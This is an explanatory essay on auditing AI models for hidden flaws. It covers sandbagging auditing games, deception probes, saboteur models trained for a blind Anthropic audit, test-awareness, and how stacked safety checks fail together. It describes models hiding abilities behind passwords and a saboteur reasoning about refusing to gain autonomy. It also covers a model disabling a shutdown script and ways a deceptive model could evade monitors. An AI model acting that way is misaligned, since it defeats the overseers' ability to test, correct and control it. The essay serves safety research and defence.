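*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game about sandbagging, which is when models conceal their abilities during tests. The game was run mainly by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and false accusations mattered a great deal in it. The red team trained two models to underperform unless their input contained a password. It also supplied three benign models and gave two of them odd habits that might attract suspicion.

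The blue team had three or four members and a harmless reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, for comparison. In the first phase, they spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and using probes. In the second, they had up to 80 more hours and could also train the models. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | After phase one | After phase two |
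|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Benign copy of the reference model | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, so tossing a coin would have done better on average. The team's probabilities are probably exaggerated, because the rules required it to give a sandbagging model at least 90% to win. Even so, after the first phase the team was confident that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

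Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, including the probabilities that model gave each possible token. Its mistakes therefore looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. The auditing team wrongly suspected Yew, which was the reference model with extra layers that did nothing except make it appear larger. The team expected a larger model to do better, and became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

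In the second phase, the team fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether their scores on the whole test rose, but it had no time to train Yew. Cedar's scores rose sharply on many tests, which exposed it. Later analysis showed that the method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points, but the team had become less suspicious of Oak and ran out of time to try this. The method could also raise false alarms, since Baobab, a benign model, improved by ten points on a science test.

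This training always removed the sandbagging but was an imperfect way to detect it. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do could therefore train it this way without deciding whether it had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now, but warn that training may remove sandbagging more easily from models with passwords than from models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals.

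The rules also protected the blue team by barring the red team from training its models to evade tools that read activations, although earlier research shows that such training can work. In an easier trial game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models, was moderately suspicious of the other, and didn't accuse any of the three benign ones. So the methods could work, but their success depended heavily on the opponent.

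### What deception probes detect

Probes were probably the blue team's best available method in the first phase. Following work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the team asked each model to play an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world. They trained a probe to distinguish the activations in the two cases, then applied it while the model took the tests.

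The probe's scores were clearly raised on Cedar across many tests. Later analysis found that they were lower when Cedar received its password, as expected if the probe was detecting sandbagging. The activations therefore contained a sign of sandbagging that the team couldn't find in the transcripts.

The same probes also gave false alarms. Double negatives triggered them in both Baobab and Oak, as the red team had hoped. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but not compared with a larger and more varied set. One of Oak's probes didn't work at all, though the auditing team noticed this in its own checks. On tic-tac-toe, the scores tended to be higher when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered on purpose. Because the auditing team couldn't tell which results were right, it relied mostly on prompts, and so missed Cedar.

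Probes had earlier succeeded on Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only when a trigger phrase appeared. But follow-up work by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that those models might only be showing a conditioned reflex. If so, a probe that works on them may not detect a model that plans its misbehavior.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think this problem affects most tests of such probes. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without any such plan, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything either. To test a detector of strategic deception, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategically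 deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack such examples.

Many existing examples of deception by models may only be role-play. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a possible breach at a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it wrote the answer like a scene in a novel, describing its posture and steady voice. MASK would label this dishonest, although a model writing fiction may not intend to deceive anyone.

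In an early version of another test, a user who claimed to be making a bioweapon asked a multiple-choice question about viruses and demanded a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to add that explanation. In other cases, the prompt may change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another developer, it maintained this so firmly that it may have believed its own false claims.

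These labelling mistakes could make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a test contains 200 answers labelled as deceptive, of which 180 are role-play and 20 are strategic deception. A probe that detects all of the role-play but none of the strategic deception, which is what matters, would still catch 90% of the answers.

Researchers can get clearer labels when a model's written reasoning openly states an intention to deceive. But they could then test a detector only on deception that the model writes down, and they most need one that works when the model doesn't write it down. They could also fine-tune a model to hold a certain belief and lie about it, but they would still have to find out whether it really held the belief, which is harder if they have trained it to conceal that belief. Smith and colleagues accept that probes trained on simple lies might also detect strategic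 ones. But they object that nobody can yet test this, so it would be hard to justify a costly decision, such as pausing a release, on a probe's result alone.

### Why a planted flaw can be unusually easy to find

Fine-tuning can leave marks that have little to do with the flaw itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave 10,000 passages of web text to 33 model organisms and to the models they came from. The passages had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions j, they calculated

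difference at j = average over passages of (activations of the fine-tuned model at j − activations of the original model at j)

The researchers translated differences in middle-layer activations into words. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. For this model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", even though neither the training data nor the web passages were about cats.

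An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of the model organisms. The best agent without these results, which could ask 50 questions, did so for 39%. For more detailed descriptions, the figures were 30% and 1%.

Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, a constant push towards baking improves the model's predictions on all of them, so the model learns to apply that push even to unrelated text. When the researchers removed the push, the models they tested got worse at predicting their training examples, but two of the three got better at predicting ordinary text.

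They found little or no trace of this kind after broad fine-tuning, such as the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. A dangerous aim that developed during broad training might therefore leave no such trace. A tool that detects what somebody recently taught a model could do very well in auditing games but be of little use against a flaw that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?*, a 2026 paper on testing explanations, also calls it unclear whether a tool that helps in these games would help with naturally occurring behaviours.

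Researchers can reduce the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. When half the training data was unrelated text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for identifying only the general topic. The mixture also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in one small Llama model. Making a flaw both strong and realistic can therefore be difficult.

Poor fine-tuning can also make flaws harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) examined models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when deciding whether to buy a car. The released versions had learned to answer with a single word, and when an auditor asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. A version that Wang and colleagues retrained could still hold a normal conversation.

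In a second set of 19 model organisms, the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations directly into likely next words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general abilities. Its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Damage from fine-tuning may therefore make an interpretability tool look worse than it would on an undamaged model.

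To limit the damage, Wang and colleagues suggest moving the fine-tuned model part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × fine-tuned weights

At q = 1 the planted behaviour has its full strength, and at q = 0 it disappears. Other model organisms had flaws that a medical model might plausibly learn by accident, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because the patient is a woman. An auditing agent's success on these was also related to how well the fine-tuning had preserved the model. A tool's score in an auditing game therefore depends partly on how the model organism was made.

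### Counting the misses

The best argument for auditing games is that they are the only setting where researchers can count what an audit misses. Anthropic uses planted behaviours for this reason, while acknowledging that they may not represent behaviours in real models. The argument seems right, because there would be even less reason to trust an inspection method that had not been tested in such games.

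Cedar alone is enough to refute the worst-case claim that the first-phase methods, as the team used them, catch every sandbagging model. No number of successes could prove such a claim for any method, because it covers models that nobody has built.

The small number of flaws also limits what a good record could show. If a tool found all 14 of the behaviours in AuditBench every time, and these were a random sample of the flaws that training can produce, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the tool misses at most 19% of all such flaws. The sample isn't random, because researchers chose flaws that they could think of, describe and train into a model. Worst-case interpretability also has to rule out flaws that nobody has thought of.

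Alarms are also easier to trust when auditors know that a flaw is likely. Suppose an audit catches 90% of deceptive models and wrongly accuses 10% of safe ones. In a game where two of five models are deceptive, an alarm is right 86% of the time. If only one in 1,000 real models is deceptive, an alarm is right less than 1% of the time. Developers who see mostly false alarms might start to explain away the correct ones too, so an audit with a good record in games could still fail in practice.

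The existing samples are also small. Taylor and colleagues had ten models, including those in the trial game, and one blue team, and say they can't estimate detection rates from this sample. Larger games with many more benign models, and planted flaws that leave fewer traces, would make the measured catch rate more accurate, but it would still be an average over the models that red teams choose to make.

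### Audits of models before release

Developers also audit models in which nobody has planted anything. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic looked for hidden goals, excessive flattery, and signs that the model only pretended to share its developers' aims. Anthropic's investigator and red-teaming agents have both found notable behaviours in real models. For example, the red-teaming agent found that Claude Opus 4's conversations could drift into a state of "spiritual bliss", which Anthropic described in the system card (the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks). Nobody was looking for that in particular, so an open-ended audit can find things that no one planted or predicted. But a behaviour that appears in ordinary conversation is much easier to find than one that appears only after a rare trigger.

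Anthropic has since tested its own audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They called these models overt saboteurs because the models weren't trained to evade an audit. They also included two benign versions for comparison.

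Petri, the automated tester, produced about 2,100 transcripts during the audit. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the five models without knowing which were saboteurs and which were benign. He identified all of them correctly. He thought it more than 97% likely that the saboteurs were trying to sabotage Anthropic, and gave each benign model a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur.

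On its own, the automated part of the audit flagged only one saboteur. For the other two, individual transcripts contained clear evidence, including statements of intent, but the overall summary omitted it and the average scores looked much like those of the benign models. If ten of the 2,100 transcripts scored 10 for misconduct instead of 2, the average would rise by only 0.04. Bowman succeeded by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, in effect looking for the worst case in the sample.

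The task was harder than it might have been because the benign models misbehaved more than the Claude models that Anthropic releases. Compared with the released version of Sonnet 4.5, all three saboteurs would have stood out by their average scores. The task was easier in another way, because the saboteurs sometimes sabotaged coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, which created more chances to catch them.

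The audit caught all three saboteurs, but with a sample this small, the true catch rate could be as low as 37% at 95% confidence. If 20% of new models were saboteurs and the audit caught 37% of them with no false alarms, a model that passed would still have a 14% chance of being a saboteur. The true catch rate for overt saboteurs is probably much higher, since the evidence was plain once somebody read it. The experiment provides no estimate for saboteurs that hide.

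Treutlein and colleagues conclude only that the audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was overtly trying to sabotage Anthropic. Anthropic has also cited its audits of models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5 as evidence that its models are unlikely to sabotage the company. Neither claim rules out a dangerous mechanism inside a model, and the blind test examined what the models wrote and did, not their activations.

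In one transcript, an employee pressed a saboteur model to deploy another AI model outside the company without authorisation. The saboteur considered whether the situation was a test, and reasoned that if it was, refusing might earn it more autonomy for sabotage later. It then refused, as a safe model should have, but its written reasoning exposed it by mentioning a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

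A more careful saboteur would leave that out. It might also recognise the tests as tests, as some current models can when asked. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from MASK and asked what job their author most likely had. It often answered AI safety researcher. Treutlein and colleagues propose repeating the audit on saboteurs trained to hide their aims and notice tests.

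## Would a weaker demand be enough?

No current method can rule out every dangerous mechanism in a large model, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for one that can. Some now aim for tools that help developers catch more problems than they would otherwise. Others think only methods based on a much fuller understanding will keep working as models change. Whether a weaker goal would be enough depends largely on how powerful the models are and on whether different safeguards tend to fail on the same models.

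### Why Nanda doesn't expect high reliability

In May 2025, Neel Nanda argued that current kinds of research won't produce a highly reliable way to evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system, with interpretability or anything else. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, though his argument doesn't depend on the figure. He was criticising his own earlier view that we have to rely on interpretability to catch a deceptive AI because it can tell testers whatever they want to hear but would struggle to fake its internal computation.

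Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws. He calls the rest of the argument "an isolated demand for rigor", because interpretability also fails the standard used to criticise those tests. Interpretability tools miss things even when a model isn't hiding anything, and researchers have no known correct answer to check their explanations against. Nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90% of a model or 99.99%. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned, but he thinks failing to show this is little evidence that the model is aligned.

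He also thinks that networks combine some clean structure with a long tail of odd heuristics, special cases and half-learned behaviours. He guesses that deception would be in the clean part. If so, researchers could find it without explaining the tail. But he isn't sure, and explaining the tail would probably take a lot of work by language models, which would make mistakes.

Behavioural methods can also go beyond simply questioning a model. Developers can ask many copies of it the same questions and look for inconsistencies, or edit its written reasoning so that the model seems to have concluded it isn't being tested. They can also read that reasoning for signs of bad intent. Nanda expects this to work best on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where the model probably has to write out the intermediate steps.

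An AI control researcher (one who designs safeguards meant to work even if a model is deceptive) agreed with most of this, but thought future models might well reason in ways people can't read. Lindsey (2026) gives some evidence for this concern in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reporting that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes tools that read activations more useful but not more reliable.

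Nanda's argument describes existing methods well but is weaker as a forecast. He acknowledges this and says he can't predict what a data centre full of automated interpretability researchers might discover.

### Would understanding 99.9% of a model be enough?

One commenter suggested a way to avoid having to prove that deception is absent. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the other 0.1%, along with any deception circuit it contained. If the part they understood was capable enough, it could help with research or oversee the original model while people worked on the rest.

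Another participant agreed in principle, but said that existing explanations covered at most about 20–50% of even the tiny parts of a model they were meant to explain. Nanda was concerned that researchers might run something they only thought they understood. The exact numerical values of a sparse autoencoder's features can carry information that is missing from the features' labels. Many heuristics that each make sense might also do something unexpected in combination. He thought the chance that a superintelligence could hide something harmful in the supposedly understood part was probably more than 0.1%, which alone would miss a 99.9% standard.

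The proposal also depends on what the 99.9% measures. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that if someone destroyed 95% of GPT-4's circuits, the remaining 5% might still get many common predictions roughly right. An explanation could therefore reproduce most of a large model's typical output while omitting most of its mechanisms.

Small differences also add up over long tasks. Suppose the understood part chooses a different token from the original model 0.1% of the time, and these differences are independent. The chance that it writes 1,000 tokens without a difference is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Many differences would be harmless, but the understood part might be much worse at long research projects than you'd expect from 99.9% agreement. Leaving out what nobody understands is still a good idea, because it would turn an impossible proof into an engineering problem, but it requires far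 more understanding than anyone has.

### Google DeepMind's change of direction

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Google DeepMind, December 2025), Nanda's team explained why it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. It was disappointed by progress towards that goal, including its own. It had spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, but had learned little about whether lower error made them more useful. Meanwhile, models had begun to show behaviours that researchers could previously only theorise about, such as recognising when they were being tested.

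The team now chooses an intermediate goal that would help with future AI, then looks for a "proxy task" that measures progress on today's models. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts, roughly "this is a test" and "this is a real user", and subtracted it from the model's activations during the tests. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

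This result shows that researchers can repair a misleading test without understanding most of the model. However, the subtracted vector might have included concepts related to misalignment, and so caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, though Google DeepMind's team doubts this. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't make it resort to blackmail, so a researcher who tried only one of those might have concluded that the model was safe.

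In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that the field had become attached to narrow plans, such as fully reverse-engineering a model to be sure it contains no deception. He would rather prepare for a case where a model does something suspicious, such as putting a security flaw in monitoring code, and people need to know whether it was malicious or just confused. This is much easier than proving that a model contains no deception, because investigators already know which behaviour to explain.

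Sometimes researchers don't need to look at activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. Nanda's team read the model's reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied.

Proxy tasks have an obvious weakness, which the team acknowledges. A lie detector that works only when a model explicitly thinks "I should lie now" could score very well on them and still miss strategic deception.

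The team replies "Maybe?" to the objection that it is giving up. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering, but not on making AI safe, and it still wants some people to pursue the more ambitious goal. One critic argued that people can rarely plan important breakthroughs in advance, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would be used. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. The incremental approach is easier to defend if developers can survive and learn from their failures, but according to the one-try argument, they can't.

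### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao defended the ambitious goal a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by printing out a few values. Each printout gives the programmer only a little information, which can be misleading, whereas a debugger can reveal many wrong assumptions at once. He thinks understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same behaviour, such as when a model might be scheming.

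Gao also expects real understanding to last longer. When someone fixes a program by changing settings until it works, the fix can suddenly fail. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice which changes to a model would break it. He argues that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without defining it precisely, just as AI companies have made models much more capable without an agreed definition of AGI. He admits that full understanding may not be possible.

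A commenter asked what full understanding of a model would enable someone to do. No person could hold in their head everything a large model has learned about the world. A weaker goal would be for a person to be able to answer any specific question about the model, given enough time. But to answer even one question perfectly, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer, which would still require accounting for the whole model. They could settle for answers that are only more robust than those from other methods, but in that case the commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious.

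This seems right about perfect answers but is a weaker objection to Gao's practical case, because an explanation that is right 99% of the time would be far better than current ones. The commenter also wants the ambitious work to continue, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* raises the related difficulty that researchers want a description of a huge model that is both detailed and short enough for people to grasp. If a person could read 50,000 pages in a working year, that would be about 100 megabytes of text, a ten-thousandth of the size of a one-terabyte model. An explanation of that length could be complete only if nearly everything in the weights was redundant or followed from a few general rules.

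Another commenter gave what may be the best argument for Gao's side. Many nearer-term methods find a sign of bad behaviour and then optimise against that sign, which encourages models to hide the behaviour. Researchers who understood the cause could correct it directly, and models might also find this harder to evade. This would justify research that looks limited now but could succeed after ten years of effort and a lot of help from AI.

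Some recent evidence favours the optimists. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. If this holds up, single neurons are much better units of explanation than most researchers believed. *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the reactions, treats the work as important but says claims that it nearly solves interpretability are overblown. In a network with a million poles, about 100,000 would still lack one main function, and researchers would also have to explain how all the poles interact.

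### Detecting most problems by 2027

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal between these positions in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the longer run, he wants a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including deception and power-seeking. He said he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI, but within 5–10 years rather than by 2027.

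Detecting "most" problems could mean several things. A tool might find every instance of 60% of the kinds of fault, in which case deception could be among the 40% it never finds. Or it might find 60% of the instances of every kind, in which case developers might catch a deceptive model by inspecting several versions of it. Neither tool would support a claim that a model has no dangerous mechanism, and Amodei didn't promise one that would.

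By late 2026, Anthropic was using interpretability much more but hadn't shown that it was close to this goal. Anthropic's safety roadmap of 19 October 2026 describes interpretability as an important part of its alignment assessments and says all recent system cards include evidence from it. The roadmap sets no dated target for interpretability and gives no detection rate. In May, Anthropic planned to validate its assessment methods on intentionally misaligned models. By October it had done some of this, but less than it intended, and it retired the wider alignment goal in its existing form while it reconsidered what goals to set.

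Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding networks, but over the past year has shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes detecting misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of real incidents. These are sensible priorities for a company whose models have already misbehaved, but they wouldn't provide a general scan for most problems.

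### What weaker demands would require

Developers could weaken the worst-case demand in several ways, and each would require something different.

| Demand | What developers would need | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A stated chance of detection | Many test models that resemble the dangerous ones | Real deceptive models evade inspection more often than the test models did |
| A search for a few named mechanisms | A definition of each mechanism and a tool that finds it in any form | The model uses a mechanism that isn't on the list |
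| Assurance only for systems weaker than superintelligence | A reliable measure of how capable a system is | The system hides its abilities, or somebody builds a stronger one |
| Inspection by automated researchers | Inspectors that people can trust, or whose work they can check | The inspectors are misaligned or make mistakes that nobody notices |

A stated chance of detection is the easiest to use in a decision, because developers can weigh it against the harm a miss would cause. But they need evidence for it. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a safeguard stops 99.9% of catastrophes would take about 3,000 realistic test cases without a failure, whereas Anthropic's blind audit of overt saboteurs had three test cases.

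A single percentage can also hide which cases a tool misses. Wiblin, introducing a July 2025 interview with Nanda, suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided that other techniques fill the gaps. Suppose a deceptive plan uses one concept ten times. If the tool recognises that concept and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all ten uses is one in ten billion. If the concept is among the other 10%, the tool will miss it every time.

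Current tools are fairly well suited to searching for named mechanisms. Google DeepMind's team found that simple probes and steering vectors usually beat sparse autoencoders when researchers already knew which concept they wanted. The search still has to cover the whole model, but only for a list of chosen properties. If the list covers 80% of the ways a model could become dangerous, and the tools find 99% of those, developers will catch about 79% of dangerous models. Perfect tools would raise this only to 80%, so once the tools are good enough, improving the list helps more. With precursor checking, Hubinger tries to make a very short list sufficient by finding something that every deceptive model needs.

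Nanda puts more weight on systems that could transform the world but fall short of superintelligence. They may be both very dangerous and very useful, and he expects them to be far easier to evaluate and control. Assurance about these systems seems the most realistic of the four demands, partly because safeguards can rely on what a system can't do. But developers then have to know those limits. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that a model might underperform on tests to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. A model that imitated a weaker one also fooled the UK AI Security Institute's auditors at first. Assurance about today's systems also doesn't prevent anyone from building more capable ones.

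Automated researchers might do work that people could never finish, such as inspecting every feature in a large dictionary. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes AI agents that outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Researchers can score that work by measuring how well the strong model performs, but they have no similar way to score a report that a model contains no deception. The blog also summarises a study in which teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

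Developers would therefore need some assurance about the inspectors before relying on their inspections. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic told US regulators in October 2026 that misaligned behaviour by its models could compromise its safety research and that its monitoring might miss subtle cases. It also said that AI systems assigned to assess other models had shown misaligned behaviour. People could start with inspectors too weak to deceive them and use each generation to check the next, but an early mistake might affect every later inspection.

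### Three checks that each miss 10%

Nanda's own proposal is to combine imperfect safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. Suppose developers have three checks: a behavioural test, a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning, and a probe on its activations. Each misses 10% of deceptive models, and developers reject any model that fails at least one check. If the errors are independent, the share of deceptive models that pass all three is

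0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

If the same deceptive models escape all three checks, 10% go undetected and the two extra checks add nothing. The table also includes intermediate cases, where some deceptive models evade every check and the checks' errors on the rest are independent. In every row, each check alone misses exactly 10% of deceptive models. The last column assumes that 20% of models are deceptive and that there are no false alarms.

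| Deceptive models that evade everything | Deceptive models that pass all three checks | Chance that a model which passes is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.27% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 10% | 2.4% |

Even if only one deceptive model in 100 can evade everything, the three checks together miss about ten times as many models as they would if their errors were independent. To detect this, developers have to run all three checks on the same deceptive test models and count how many pass every one, because measuring each check separately won't reveal it. If none of 300 test models passed all three, developers could say with 95% confidence only that the combined miss rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would again take about 3,000 test models.

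How developers combine the checks also matters. Nanda suggests using cheap probes as a first layer of monitoring and running more expensive checks only when a probe raises an alarm. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the later checks never run on anything the probe misses. If each of the three checks catches 90% of deceptive models, their errors are independent, and all three must raise an alarm before anyone acts, together they catch only about 73% (0.9^3). The first layer therefore has to be very sensitive, even if that means more false alarms.

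An adversarial model makes the checks more likely to fail together, because it has a reason to look for behaviour that passes all of them. If it can tell when it is being watched, it can behave well during the test, keep its plan out of its written reasoning and avoid thinking about the plan at all, which would also leave the probe little to detect. Kumari reports that Anthropic sees this kind of awareness as a threat to both its behavioural tests and its monitoring.

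Developers should therefore choose an additional check for its independence as well as its accuracy. If the existing checks all miss the same 10% of deceptive models, adding a fourth that misses only those same models leaves the combined miss rate at 10%. A much less accurate check that misses half of all deceptive models, but independently of the others, would cut the combined rate to 5%. Interpretability could be very useful in this role without being highly reliable, as long as the models that fool the other checks don't also tend to fool it.
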